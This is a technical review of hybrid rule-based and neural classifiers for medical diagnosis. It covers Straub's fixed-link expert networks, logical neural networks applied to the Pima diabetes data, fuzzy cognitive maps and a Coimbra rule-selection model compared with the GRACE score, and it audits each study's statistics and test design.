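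A cutoff makes a weighted average behave partly like "and". With two yes-or-no findings, equal weights and a decision cutoff of 0.75, a patient needs both findings for a positive result. Milbrath and colleagues put cutoffs inside the network, so that a rule changes its conclusion only if its output falls between a lower and an upper limit. Training does not adjust these limits, and they only approximate "and", because values of 1.0 and 0.6 average 0.8, which passes a lower limit of 0.75. Other hybrid classifiers replace the average with operators designed to behave like "and" and "or".

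### The argument for forbidding new links

Straub argues for this design by pointing out that training a neural network strengthens any connection that reduces error on past cases, whether it reflects a cause, a coincidence or a skewed sample. The network may also learn a pattern that discrimination law forbids a program to use. If people approve every link in advance, training can adjust only the weights of approved links. Straub (2023), in *Review and assessment of prior work on and future directions*, says that training cannot "jump out of" the pathways that people created or validated, so these systems don't learn invalid or non-causal associations. The NDSU Research Foundation, the university's licensing arm, also advertises lower legal risk in *Gradient Descent Training for Defensible Artificial Intelligence* and lists diagnosis as a use, but offers no evidence for either.

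Because training cannot add new links, a reviewer can check the few dozen rules before training starts, and the list will be the same afterward, although the program could still learn something invalid.

A link can be biased even when people have approved it. Liang and Straub (2021), in *Deceptive Online Content Detection Using Only Message Characteristics*, used the system to judge whether political statements were true. Their dataset left out speakers' names so that a program could not learn a bias against particular names. But their networks, in which people had approved every link, included each speaker's party, state and job. Each of these was given the average truth score of all statements from that group, so two people could get different scores for the same statement because they lived in different states.

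An approved input can also stand in for a forbidden one. Suppose the designers of a treatment-planning system exclude ethnicity but approve a link from home district to expected benefit. If ethnic groups tend to live in different districts, and hospitals treated some groups worse in the past, training can reproduce that unequal treatment by raising the weight on district.

If experts leave out the link from age to heart disease, the network cannot learn that age matters. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so training may compensate by giving too much weight to the link from blood pressure, even though experts were right to include it. Straub acknowledges that the design suits only problems that people already understand well, whereas a neural network can model problems that they do not.

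Straub contrasts the design with networks that start from "crude rules" and refine them. Knowledge-based artificial neural networks had worked this way three decades earlier, but Straub reports that a Google Scholar search found no working examples. The 2021 experiments therefore did not compare the system with its closest predecessors, so they cannot show whether forbidding new links reduces accuracy.

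### Tests on simulated networks

In the 2021 experiments, a program generated a random "truth" network of 11 facts and 11 rules. It copied the links into a second network, reset the weights, trained the copy for one round, and compared the two networks' values for a chosen fact. Straub repeated this 1,000 times for each of several kinds of copy and left out runs in which the program could not calculate that fact's value.

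| Links in the trained network | Mean absolute error | Median error | Runs with error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the truth network | 0.094 | 0.068 | 63% |
| Half of the rules changed | 0.082 | 0.059 | 70% |
| 50% more rules added | 0.098 | 0.069 | 62% |
| Random | 0.275 | 0.256 | 22% |
| Every fact linked to every other | 0.315 | 0.280 | 25% |

Starting with random links instead of the right ones roughly tripled the error. But the ground truth was itself a synthetic network built from the same averaging rules, so no case required negation or findings that reinforce each other, as real diseases might. The fully connected network also used Straub's averaging rules, so its error of 0.315 is weak evidence of how an ordinary neural network would have done.

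Training added little accuracy. In networks of 100 facts and 100 rules, the mean error was 0.090 after one round, 0.083 after 100 rounds and 0.091 after 1,000. The median fell from 0.064 to 0.038 over the same range, because more training improved the good runs and made the bad ones worse. Most of the accuracy came from copying the truth network's links, which is not possible for a real disease.

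In these runs, training and testing also used the same starting values, so a low error shows only that the weights could fit one case. In a harder version, Straub drew new values for each training round and then tested the network on the original ones. The network's mean error after 100 rounds was 0.078, which suggests that the weights worked for values other than those used in training. Training on several routes through the network helped more. In Straub's *Assessment of Gradient Descent Trained Rule-Fact Network Expert System Multi-Path Training Technique* (2021), this reduced the mean error to 0.058 with the right links, compared with 0.178 with random ones.

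The most awkward result is that changing half the rules did no harm. Straub takes this as a sign that the method tolerates mistakes in the rule base, but also suggests that training may have compensated for the wrong rules, leaving the weights and intermediate facts far from their true values. If so, accurate outputs are not evidence that the rules are right, and a weight that a doctor takes as medical knowledge may be a correction for a mistake elsewhere. The sparsity of the networks may also explain the result. Many of the changed rules probably had no effect on the fact being tested, and runs in which a change cut the route to that fact would have been left out of the average.

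Choosing when to stop was difficult with the 2024 version. Milbrath and colleagues found a mean error of 0.128 after ten rounds, 0.143 after 250 and 0.128 after 500. Keeping the best result from all 500 rounds would have reduced the error to 0.011. That figure is too favourable because identifying the best result required the right answer, which a hospital would not have for a new patient.

An older experiment gives better evidence that training the weights alone can help, because it compared trained weights with ones a human expert had tuned by hand. *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations* (2013) describes a classifier with about 50 rules and MYCIN-style certainty factors. Training started from three sets of weights: all zeros, an expert's first estimates, and estimates that the expert had refined by trial and error. All three trained versions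 beat the best hand-tuned one and performed at a level the expert had thought unattainable with such simple rules. The version that started from the expert's best estimates did best. The three versions ended up with different weights, so the data did not determine a single correct set.

### Ten surgical patients

In *Assessment of the Use of Patient Vital Sign Data for Preventing Misidentification*, Maul and Straub (2022) tested the system as a way to catch patient mix-ups by checking whether the vital signs on a monitor fit the patient named in the chart. They used records from ten patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital who were under anaesthesia for more than 70 minutes.

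Each network had three rules and four inputs: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and the carbon dioxide level at the end of each breath. Two rules each combined a pair of inputs, and the third combined the results. In most set-ups, Maul and Straub divided each measurement by the highest value in any patient, so a heart rate of 53 became 53/135 = 0.393. They trained the network on ten minutes of one patient's data, always with 0.5 as the target output, and recorded a baseline output. They then entered seven readings from each of the ten patients, taken about half an hour later in the operations. A patient counted as a match if the outputs were, on average, within a set margin of the baseline. They repeated this with each patient as the one to recognise.

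The 60 set-ups tested covered every combination of three networks, five ways of preparing the data and four ways of calculating the baseline. In the best one, with a margin of 0.025, the right patient matched in nine of the ten trials, but an average of 1.9 of the nine wrong patients also matched per trial. Used as an alarm for mix-ups, this set-up would have missed about 21% of them and raised a false alarm for one of the ten correctly identified patients. The right patient was the closest match in only five trials. In the worst set-ups, nobody matched at any margin.

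Ten patients are enough to show that vital signs can separate some people for half an hour, which might justify a larger study, but too few to establish an error rate. Maul and Straub's best set-up succeeded on nine of the ten. Even if they had chosen it in advance, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. They chose it after seeing how all 60 set-ups performed on the same ten patients, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

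The training and test readings also came from the same operation. During anaesthesia, a ventilator often sets the breathing rate, so the network may have relied partly on the ventilator's settings. Detecting a mix-up between two wards, or on another day, would be a harder test. Maul and Straub present the system as an extra check alongside wristbands and questions, and they did not compare it with a random forest or a neural network.

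The study also shows that human approval of links can be a weak check. The first network grouped the inputs in a medically natural way, with blood pressure and heart rate feeding a "heart" fact and the two breathing measurements feeding an "oxygen" fact. The network that scored best paired heart rate with carbon dioxide, and breathing rate with blood pressure. Maul and Straub suggest that linking these signs may have an advantage. But under the rule formula, all three networks calculate a weighted average of the same four inputs, and each can reach any set of weights that the others can. The differences in score must therefore come from how the program ran and trained the networks. If designers choose links by their scores, the links are no longer an independent check on what the data suggest.

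### Automated design and the claim to rival neural networks

Designing a network by hand takes time and a good understanding of the problem. In *Automating the Design and Development of Gradient Descent Trained Expert System Networks*, Straub (2022) proposes starting with more facts and rules than the task needs. The program trains this oversized network and removes parts of it, a person reviews what is left, and the program trains it again. The lowest mean error was 3.9%, with a median of 1.2%. These figures appear to be differences between output values, as in the earlier simulations, not the share of cases classified wrongly.

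Automation saves labour but weakens the argument for the design. The reviewer now starts from a list of links selected because they fitted the data, rather than from medical knowledge, and could easily approve a coincidence that sounds medically plausible.

Straub also states that the original system made decisions "at levels rivaling those reported by neural network systems". This claim is probably based on the study of political statements, in which Liang and Straub tried twelve networks on a dataset of 12,836 statements, using 80% for training. The best networks classified 62.4% of the test statements correctly as true or false, and the worst classified 53.8% correctly. Random guessing would average 50%. On a scale with six grades of truth, the first five networks matched about 20% of a sample of training statements, against 17% for random guessing.

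Even 62.4% may be slightly too high. Liang and Straub appear to have calculated the average truth scores for parties, states and jobs from the whole dataset, which would have leaked some information about the test statements into the inputs. The claim also relies on "reported" scores for neural networks, which is weaker evidence than running both methods on the same cases under the same conditions. Similar scores on a task that is hard for every method are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on an easier one, and the task here was not diagnosis.

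### Fixed links in newer medical work

We found no medical test of Straub's system from 2025 or 2026, and no direct comparison of it with a random forest. The closest recent work uses a different design that also keeps its links fixed. *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis* (Zakaria, 2026) starts from a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram in which weighted arrows show how strongly each concept raises or lowers another. A table lists the permitted arrows, and training can change only their weights.

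This design avoids two limits of averaging. Weights run from −1 to 1, so a finding can count against a diagnosis. The program adds the weighted findings and passes the total through a sigmoid, so several findings together can support a diagnosis more strongly than any one of them.

Doctors can also intervene during training. After each step, the new weight is

(1 − α) × trained weight + α × doctor's recommended weight,

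where α sets how much the doctor's opinion counts. In Zakaria's example, the arrow from chest pain to heart disease has a weight of 0.60, a doctor recommends 0.80, and α is 0.3. The weight becomes 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.66. For a patient with high blood pressure to degree 0.8 and chest pain to degree 0.6, this raises the heart disease score only from 0.66 to 0.67. (Zakaria's paper prints 0.69, which its formula does not give.)

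Zakaria compared the system with random forests, neural networks and other models on three public datasets: 303 heart disease records, 569 breast cancer records and 195 voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease. The comparison used 20 random splits of each dataset into parts for training, choosing settings and testing. Zakaria presents the system as a transparent tool that doctors can edit, not as a replacement for more powerful models.

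However, no doctor took part in these comparisons. Zakaria calculated the "expert" weights from the correlation between each measurement and the diagnosis in the training data. He describes them as a way to make the comparison reproducible, not as a substitute for asking physicians in a clinical study. The permitted links ran from every measurement directly to the diagnosis, so the ban on new links would not have excluded any misleading measurements.

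## Predicting diabetes from logical rules with learned weights and thresholds

Logical neural networks also start from links that people choose, but they combine facts with trainable versions of "and" and "or" instead of averages. Riegel, Gray and colleagues at IBM Research introduced the design in *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) and tested it on theorem proving and other reasoning tasks. Each unit represents one part of a logical formula. Limits on the weights ensure that an "and" unit keeps behaving like "and" throughout training, which knowledge-based artificial neural networks did not guarantee.

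Lu and colleagues applied the design to diabetes, training both the weights and the thresholds. Their best rules beat a random forest on both accuracy and AUROC. A medical informatics conference published the study in 2025 with the same main figures. If the result holds, using readable rules does not reduce accuracy on this task, but both the formulas and the results table give reasons to doubt it.

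### A trainable "and"

For two conditions that hold to degrees x and y, the network's "and" is

max(0, min(1, β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y))).

The terms 1 − x and 1 − y measure how far each condition falls short of being fully true. The calculation starts from β, subtracts each shortfall multiplied by its weight, and replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Suppose glucose is high to degree 0.9, BMI is high to degree 0.6, and β is 1:

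- With weights of 1 and 1, the output is 1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5.
- With weights of 1 and 2, it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.1.

Doubling the BMI weight lowered the score because, in this formula, a larger weight subtracts more when a patient falls short of a condition and changes nothing when the patient fully meets it. In the weighted sum at the start of this report, a larger weight raised the score. A clinician who reads "BMI: weight 2" therefore needs to know which kind of model it comes from.

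The formula avoids the main weakness of averaging. When one condition is fully true and the other is fully false, the formula with weights of 1 gives 0, while averaging gives 0.5. Multiplication, which Fu uses for "and", gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the example, but it has no weights to train.

"Or" follows from "and", because "A or B" is false only when A and B are both false:

or(x, y) = 1 − and(1 − x, 1 − y).

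With β and both weights set to 1, this equals x + y, capped at 1. Two weak findings of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to 0.5, so findings can reinforce each other, unlike in an average. "Not" is 1 − x.

### Why training cannot drop a condition

The formula behaves like "and" only for some values of β and the weights. For example, with β at 1 and both weights at 0.1, a patient who meets neither condition would score 0.8. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) derives limits on β and the weights from the truth table of "and". The designer picks a number α between ½ and 1. Values of at least α count as true, and values of at most 1 − α count as false.

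| Limit | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| β − (1 − α)(w₁ + w₂) ≥ α | If both conditions are true, the output is true |
| β − αw₁ ≤ 1 − α | If the first condition is false, the output is false, even if the second is fully true |
| β − αw₂ ≤ 1 − α | If the second condition is false, the output is false, even if the first is fully true |

Ordinary gradient descent would ignore these limits, so training needs an extra procedure that keeps the weights within them.

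When α is 1, the first limit becomes β ≥ 1, and the other two become w₁ ≥ β and w₂ ≥ β. Neither weight can fall below 1. Choosing a smaller α doesn't help, because combining the first two limits gives

w₁ ≥ 1 + w₂(1 − α)/(2α − 1),

which is never less than 1. Longer rules also restrict α itself. A rule with n conditions can satisfy the limits only if α is greater than n/(n + 1), which is about 0.857 for six conditions.

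Unlike most of the earlier designs, this one does not let training cancel an expert's condition by shrinking its weight to zero, so the condition still affects the score even when the expert is wrong. If someone adds a useless condition to a diabetes rule, every patient who clearly fails it gets a score close to zero, however high her glucose is.

Riegel and colleagues treat this as a defect, because a weight of zero would remove an unhelpful input. They first try adding slack, s, to each weight's limit, which loosens it to β − αw − s ≤ 1 − α. Training then adds a penalty proportional to s × w. With α and β at 1, a weight of 0.3 needs slack of 0.7, so s × w is 0.21. A weight of 0 needs slack of 1 and a weight of 1 needs none, so s × w is 0 in both cases. The penalty therefore pushes each weight toward 0, which removes the condition from the rule, or toward 1, which makes it a full member.

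A weight between 0 and 1 changes what the rule means. With weights of 1 and 0.3, a patient who fully meets the first condition and completely fails the second still scores 0.7. Riegel and colleagues warn that slack makes a model harder to interpret and encourages overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training patients. Their second remedy reshapes the function inside each unit whenever the weights change, which lets weights reach zero without slack but requires a separate function for each unit.

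Lu and colleagues print the strict limits, with no slack, and do not report the value of α.

### The soft threshold

The conditions in these diabetes rules have the form "glucose above θ", where training sets θ. The method comes from *LNN-EL* (2021), a system for matching names in short texts to database entries, which Lu helped to develop. A natural way to score such a condition is to keep the measurement f if it exceeds θ and to output 0 otherwise. That creates a jump at θ, which gradient descent cannot handle, so the system uses a smooth substitute:

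f × σ(f − θ).

Suppose f runs from 0 to 1 and θ is 0.5.

| Measurement f | With a strict threshold | With the soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.244 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.256 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.385 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.622 |

As f crosses the threshold, moving from 0.49 to 0.51, the strict version jumps from 0 to 0.51, but the soft version rises only from about 0.244 to 0.256. "Glucose above θ" therefore implies a sharper cutoff than the model applies. The model multiplies the glucose value by a factor that rises gradually from 0.38 to 0.62.

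Changing the threshold also has little effect. For a patient with f = 0.5, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the output only from 0.275 to 0.225. Lu and colleagues suggest that health professionals could adjust the model's decision-making, but a doctor who corrected a threshold by hand would barely change the score. Multiplying f − θ by 500 before applying the sigmoid would restore a sharp step, with outputs of 0.003 and 0.507 on either side of a threshold of 0.5. The slope would then be almost zero for patients far from the threshold, so their data would contribute little to training.

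The learned thresholds also don't reliably show what counts as a high value. Lu and colleagues report glucose thresholds below the dataset's median of 117 mg/dL. They suggest that low thresholds compensate for how strict a rule becomes when it joins many conditions with "and". If so, each threshold depends on how many other conditions the rule contains, and a doctor should not read it as a medical cut-off.

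The soft threshold causes a bigger problem when it feeds into the strict "and". Lu and colleagues describe inputs and thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, so a condition's output can never exceed σ(1) = 0.731 and always falls short of 1 by at least 0.269. Four conditions fall short by a total of at least 1.076, so with β and the weights at 1, an "and" of four or more conditions would output exactly 0 for every patient. Other values don't help, because the limits allow a larger β only if the weights grow too.

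Yet the two most accurate models each contain an "and" of that length, one with four conditions and one with six. If those parts always gave 0, the models could not use glucose or BMI, but Lu and colleagues report significant weights for both, so the trained models must have differed from the printed formulas. The most likely explanation is slack, since *LNN-EL* uses a relaxed "and" with slack in all three limits. In that case, the trained rules are not guaranteed to make every condition count or to preserve the meaning of "and".

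### Five sets of rules for 768 women

The patients come from the Pima Indian Diabetes dataset, a common benchmark. It covers 768 women aged 21 or over from the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of diabetes. There are eight measurements: number of pregnancies, glucose two hours after a sugar drink, blood pressure, skin fold thickness, insulin, BMI, age and a score for family history. Of the 768 women, 268 count as diabetic. (Lu and colleagues print 258, but their figure of 500 women without diabetes leaves 268.)

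Lu and colleagues wrote five sets of rules. They describe the rules as based on medical knowledge but report no separate review by clinicians. In the table below, each pair of brackets holds conditions joined by "and". Each condition requires its measurement to exceed a learned threshold.

| Model | Rules |
|---|---|
| Glucose–BMI | (glucose, BMI) |
| Family–insulin | (family history, insulin, age) |
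| Balanced | (family history, age) or (pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure) or (skin fold, insulin, BMI) |
| Multi-pathway | (family history, age) or (glucose, insulin, BMI, skin fold, blood pressure, pregnancies) |
| Comprehensive | (glucose, insulin, BMI, pregnancies) or (family history, insulin) |

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients in a held-out test set of 154 women, 55 of them with diabetes:

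| Model | Cases found (of 55) | False alarms (of 99) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose–BMI | 20 | 6 | 73.38% | 0.8035 |
| Family–insulin | 2 | 1 | 64.94% | 0.6509 |
| Balanced | 30 | 7 | 79.22% | 0.8257 |
| Multi-pathway | 33 | 8 | 80.52% | 0.8457 |
| Comprehensive | 29 | 4 | 80.52% | 0.8399 |

The random forest had an accuracy of 76.95% and an AUROC of 0.8342, the best of five conventional models.

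The family–insulin rule found only 3.6% of the cases. Calling all 154 women healthy would have been 64.3% accurate, and the rule classified only one more woman correctly than that. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the strictness of joining three conditions with "and". The low AUROC suggests a second cause, that combining these three measurements in this way ranks patients poorly.

The glucose–BMI rule ranked the women fairly well (AUROC 0.80) but found only 36% of the cases. A lower cut-off would have found more. With only two measurements, the rule came within about 0.03 of the random forest's AUROC, so glucose and BMI probably contain most of the useful information for ranking these women.

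Adding alternatives joined by "or" helped, because a woman can then qualify in more than one way. The multi-pathway and comprehensive models each made 30 errors, but the multi-pathway model found four more cases and raised four more false alarms. A clinic screening for diabetes would probably prefer the multi-pathway model.

### Auditing the comparison with the random forest

The conventional models do not seem to have faced the same test. Accuracy on 154 patients has to be a whole number divided by 154. The best rule models pass this check, with 124/154 = 80.52%, and so do the other three. The conventional models do not. Multiplying each of their accuracies by 154, and then by all 768 patients in the dataset, gives:

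| Model | Accuracy | × 154 | × 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.95% | 118.5 | 591.0 |
| Support vector machine | 76.69% | 118.1 | 589.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.17% | 117.3 | 585.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 75.39% | 116.1 | 579.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10% | 109.5 | 546.0 |

All five give whole numbers, to one decimal place, for 768 patients, but none does for 154. Recall has the same mismatch, since the random forest's 58.76% would mean finding 32.3 of the 55 cases.

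The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, support the same conclusion. The random forest's precision and recall should give an F1 of 0.642, but the table lists 0.638. All five conventional models have small gaps like this, which arise when researchers average each statistic separately over several rounds of cross-validation. The rule models' F1 scores follow exactly from their precision and recall.

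Lu and colleagues probably tested the rule models once, on 154 women, and the conventional models by cross-validation over all 768. This is an inference from the printed figures, since the paper describes only the single 80/20 split. If it is right, the two groups of models were tested on different sets of patients, and part of the gap between their results may come from an easy test set.

The gap would be small even if both models had been tested on the same patients. A difference of 3.57 percentage points is five or six of 154 women. The standard error, or how much accuracy typically varies between random samples of this size, is about 3.2 points. The multi-pathway model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%, a range that includes the random forest's 76.95%. The AUROC gap of 0.012, with a standard error of about 0.036, is even weaker evidence of a difference.

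Lu and colleagues also tried five sets of rules and highlighted the best. They mention no separate patients for choosing between models or settings, so the best reported result is likely somewhat too high. If five equally good models were each tested on a different group of 154 patients, the best result would exceed their true accuracy by almost 4 percentage points on average, just by chance. The effect is probably smaller here because the five rule sets were tested on the same patients and were not equally good.

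The multi-pathway model's lead over the random forest also comes almost entirely from fewer false alarms. It found 60.0% of the cases and the random forest 58.8%, a difference of less than one woman in 55. Its precision was 80.5%, compared with 70.7% for the random forest. A different cut-off might have given the random forest a similar balance, but the paper does not report results at other cut-offs.

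The study does not show how the rules compare with an ordinary neural network, because none was among the conventional models. Lu and colleagues say they chose these models for their interpretability. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite random forests and support vector machines as examples of models that can become opaque.

The rule models perform respectably for this dataset, with an accuracy near 80% and an AUROC near 0.85. They may match a random forest, but the results are too uncertain to show that they are better. A fair test would run all the models on the same repeated splits and choose the rules without looking at the test patients. Other groups have since tested logical neural networks, and a later section covers their results with the wider evidence on accuracy.

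### Zeros that stand for missing measurements

The dataset has zeros in place of missing measurements, a well-known fault that especially affects rules with many conditions. A copy of the original description at Temple University lists the missing values as "None", but documentation from the R Project points out that the data contain physically impossible values, such as a blood pressure of 0. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* counts 374 women with a zero for insulin, 227 for skin fold thickness, 35 for blood pressure and 5 for glucose.

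Lu and colleagues appear to have left the zeros in. Their data summary lists a minimum of 0 for all four of these measurements and for BMI. It also lists a median insulin value of 30.5, which is plausible only if the zeros count as real values. They do not mention replacing the zeros before training.

A missing value recorded as zero fails a rule's condition, because the soft threshold turns an f of 0 into exactly 0, whatever θ is. Both halves of the comprehensive model require insulin, so under a strict "and" the model could not predict diabetes for any woman without an insulin value, and almost half of the women in the dataset have none. With slack, the penalty for a missing value could be smaller, and training may have reduced the insulin weight for this reason. A clinician might then read a low weight as evidence that insulin matters little, when it partly reflects missing tests.

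The original logical neural network handles missing data better. Riegel and colleagues give every fact a lower and an upper bound, which are 0 and 1 when the fact is unknown. Suppose a rule requires high glucose and high insulin, with β and both weights at 1. For a woman whose glucose is high to degree 0.9 and who had no insulin test, the output is between 0 and 0.9. A doctor who sees that range knows to order the test. The formulas in the diabetes study use a single number for each condition, so they cannot distinguish "unknown" from "no".

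Filling in missing values carelessly can do more damage than leaving them as zeros. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* describes replacing each missing value with the median for women with the same diagnosis, diabetic or not. This leaks the diagnosis into the data. Diabetic women without an insulin test all receive one value, and non-diabetic women without a test all receive another, so a model can use the insulin column to identify the diagnosis. Nobody could prepare a new patient's data this way, because her diagnosis is what the program has to predict.

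Accuracy figures from separate papers on this dataset are almost impossible to compare because researchers prepare the data and test their models differently. *Next-generation diabetes diagnosis and personalized diet-activity management* (2025) reports 97% accuracy for a random forest on the Pima data, 20 points more than Lu and colleagues found. The type of model and the source of the patients are the same, so the gap must come from how researchers prepared the data, set up the forest or tested it. A lead of 3.57 points is small compared with that gap, so it is weak evidence of which kind of model is better.

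According to *Medical-informed machine learning*, which uses the same dataset to compare ways of adding medical knowledge to models, the outcome is a diagnosis of diabetes within five years. Lu and colleagues instead describe the task as determining whether a woman has diabetes. The glucose values fit the five-year description, because the highest is 199 mg/dL and doctors diagnose diabetes at 200 in this test. The rules therefore predict future diabetes rather than detect existing cases, and a woman counted as a false alarm may have developed diabetes after the five years ended.

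Because all the patients are women from one high-risk population, the learned weights and thresholds may not suit men or people with other backgrounds. *Medical-informed machine learning* also notes ethical concerns about how researchers collected the data.

### Newer logical networks

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 tackle the problems of weights that cannot reach zero and thresholds that do not behave as written. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, use a weight that states how probable it is that a rule requires a condition. A condition that holds to degree x, with weight w, contributes the factor

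1 − w(1 − x),

and "and" multiplies the factors together. For the earlier patient, with glucose high to degree 0.9 and BMI to degree 0.6, weights of 1 and 1 give 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Lowering the BMI weight to 0.5 gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and lowering it to 0 leaves 0.9, as if the rule did not mention BMI. No slack is necessary. A negative weight means that the rule requires the condition to be absent, and a further term allows for relevant facts that nobody measured.

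These networks give experts less control because they find their own rules in the data. They therefore count as hybrid classifiers only if experts then review those rules. Perreault and colleagues contrast them with logical neural networks, which need a person to supply a template for the rules.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) instead tries to turn a trained network into an exact logical formula, using the same family of logic as the "and" in the diabetes study. Only one network in its experiments gave a formula that needed no approximation, and that formula solved an artificial puzzle about body shapes and jacket colours with 97.2% accuracy. On the Cleveland heart disease data, the method picked out a measurement that doctors already knew to be the strongest predictor, which the paper presents as a check on the method, not a clinical discovery. Real patient data seem to be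 harder to reduce to an exact formula than puzzles are.

Logical rules can also work alongside a conventional neural network. For Alzheimer's disease, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built NeuroSymAD, which uses a neural network to analyze brain scans and symbolic reasoning to incorporate clinical information such as biomarkers and medical history. This division suits the task because nobody can write rules for individual points in an image, but the part of the diagnosis that depends on the scan remains opaque.

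Unlike the Pima study, *From MLPs to Logic* (2026) compares rules with a neural network, though no expert wrote the rules. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained a neural network, fitted a decision tree to imitate it, and converted the tree's branches into rules. They then removed rules that added nothing or did harm. On a different diabetes dataset, eight rules reached 73% accuracy, compared with 77% for the network. On breast cancer data, four rules reached 92%, compared with 94%.

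The rules use hard thresholds, so "greater than" outputs only 1 or 0. This is possible because the thresholds come from the decision tree and stay fixed, so gradient descent never has to adjust them. A doctor who reads one of these rules sees exactly the test that the program applies, but the hard thresholds lower accuracy by two to four percentage points on these datasets.

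## Choosing which clinical rules to apply to each patient

Most hybrid classifiers give a rule the same weight for every patient. A research group at the University of Coimbra in Portugal instead trains a model to select which rules to trust for each patient. The group uses it to predict death after an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart muscle that often means a heart attack. The method is meant to imitate a doctor who knows many rules but applies only those that suit the patient.

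*A New Approach for Interpretability and Reliability in Clinical Risk Prediction* (Valente, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) presents the method. *Machine learning models' assessment* (Sousa, Paredes and colleagues, 2024) compares it with GRACE, the risk score that Portuguese hospitals use most for these patients.

### Verdicts, a selector and a vote

Each rule tests one measurement and predicts either death or survival for every patient, such as "death if the patient is 67 or older, otherwise survival". Valente and colleagues set each threshold at the midpoint between the average among patients who died and the average among survivors. They used only measurements that appear in established heart risk scores. For the 2024 study, a clinical partner also validated the rules.

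Most of the patients that a rule like this predicts will die actually survive. A selector therefore estimates when each rule will be right. For every past patient, a rule gets the label 1 if its prediction was correct and 0 otherwise. A separate model for each rule learns to predict that label from all the patient's measurements, not only the one in the rule.

Sousa and colleagues describe the last step as a vote. The program keeps the rules it predicts will be correct, and the score is the share of those rules that predict death. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of death.

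The example patient is a 74-year-old with a heart rate of 96, a systolic blood pressure of 142, no signs of heart failure (class I on the four-step Killip scale) and no previous stroke. The thresholds below come from the 2021 study, but the patient and the chances are invented.

| Rule predicts death if | Patient | Verdict | Chance that the verdict is correct | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age is 67 or over | 74 | Death | 0.62 | Yes |
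| Heart rate is 83 or over | 96 | Death | 0.70 | Yes |
| Blood pressure is below 135 | 142 | Survival | 0.45 | No |
| Killip class is II or higher | I | Survival | 0.55 | Yes |
| Patient has had a stroke | No | Survival | 0.30 | No |

Two of the three accepted rules predict death, so the score is 0.67 and the program predicts death. Without the selector, the score would be two out of five, or 0.40, and the program would predict survival.

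### The comparison with GRACE

GRACE, named after the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events, is a points score based on eight facts about the patient. For example, an age of 70 to 79 adds 73 points, and Killip class IV adds 64. The total ranges from 2 to 383.

*Development of Clinical Risk Models* (Sousa, 2022), a master's thesis from the same group, describes an 87-year-old patient with a heart rate of 98, a blood pressure of 120 and a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 140.8 µmol/L. GRACE assigns 91 points for age, 13 for heart rate, 37 for blood pressure and 11 for creatinine, for a total of 152. High risk starts at 141 points, or at 155 for a heart attack with ST elevation, a pattern on the heart tracing that itself adds 30 points. GRACE therefore classifies this patient as high risk with or without ST elevation.

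GRACE is still a serious competitor. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction* reports that its AUROC is generally about 0.80 to 0.90, though hospitals may need to recalibrate it for their own patients. The systematic review *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome* finds that traditional scores are still more common in practice than machine-learned models.

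Sousa and colleagues had records of 1,544 patients admitted in Coimbra between 2009 and 2016, and predicted death within six months. Their results match those in the thesis, where Sousa used the 1,392 patients with complete records, of whom 194 died. (The 2024 article's description of the patients lists only 150 deaths.)

The main measure was the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is the square root of their product. Specificity is the share of survivors whom a model classifies correctly. Naive Bayes, one of the comparison models, combines the evidence from each finding as if the findings were independent.

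| Model | Geometric mean (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Stability | Agreement with GRACE's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected rules | 74.7% (68.9–80.1) | 73.4% | 76.6% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.4% (67.9–79.2) | 71.6% | 77.9% | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Logistic regression | 73.6% (67.3–79.6) | 68.2% | 80.0% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| GRACE | 72.1% (68.2–76.6) | 84.0% | 62.1% | 0.51 | 1 (by definition) |
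| Decision tree | 72.0% (59.4–77.1) | 70.8% | 74.0% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

At these percentages, the selected rules would miss about 21 more deaths than GRACE among the 1,392 patients and raise about 174 fewer false alarms. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, and the result depends heavily on the cut-offs. Sousa chose the cut-off that worked best for the rules but used the standard one for GRACE. In the 2021 study, the rules beat GRACE by 74% to 47% on the geometric mean but only by 0.81 to 0.79 on AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off.

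The lead over naive Bayes is a third of a percentage point, while the intervals are more than 11 points wide. Sousa and colleagues call the difference statistically significant (p = 0.005). However, their test compared ten reshuffles of the same patients, so it shows that the lead is consistent across reshuffles but not that it would hold for new patients.

The comparison models were also at a disadvantage. Sousa left Killip class out of the logistic regression, although mortality rose from 6% in class I to 59% in class IV. Her version of GRACE was approximate, because she counted every patient in Killip class IV as having had a cardiac arrest. For all the models, the creatinine and Killip values appear to be the highest recorded during the stay. If so, they may reflect a decline after admission, which a doctor could not have known about when the patient arrived.

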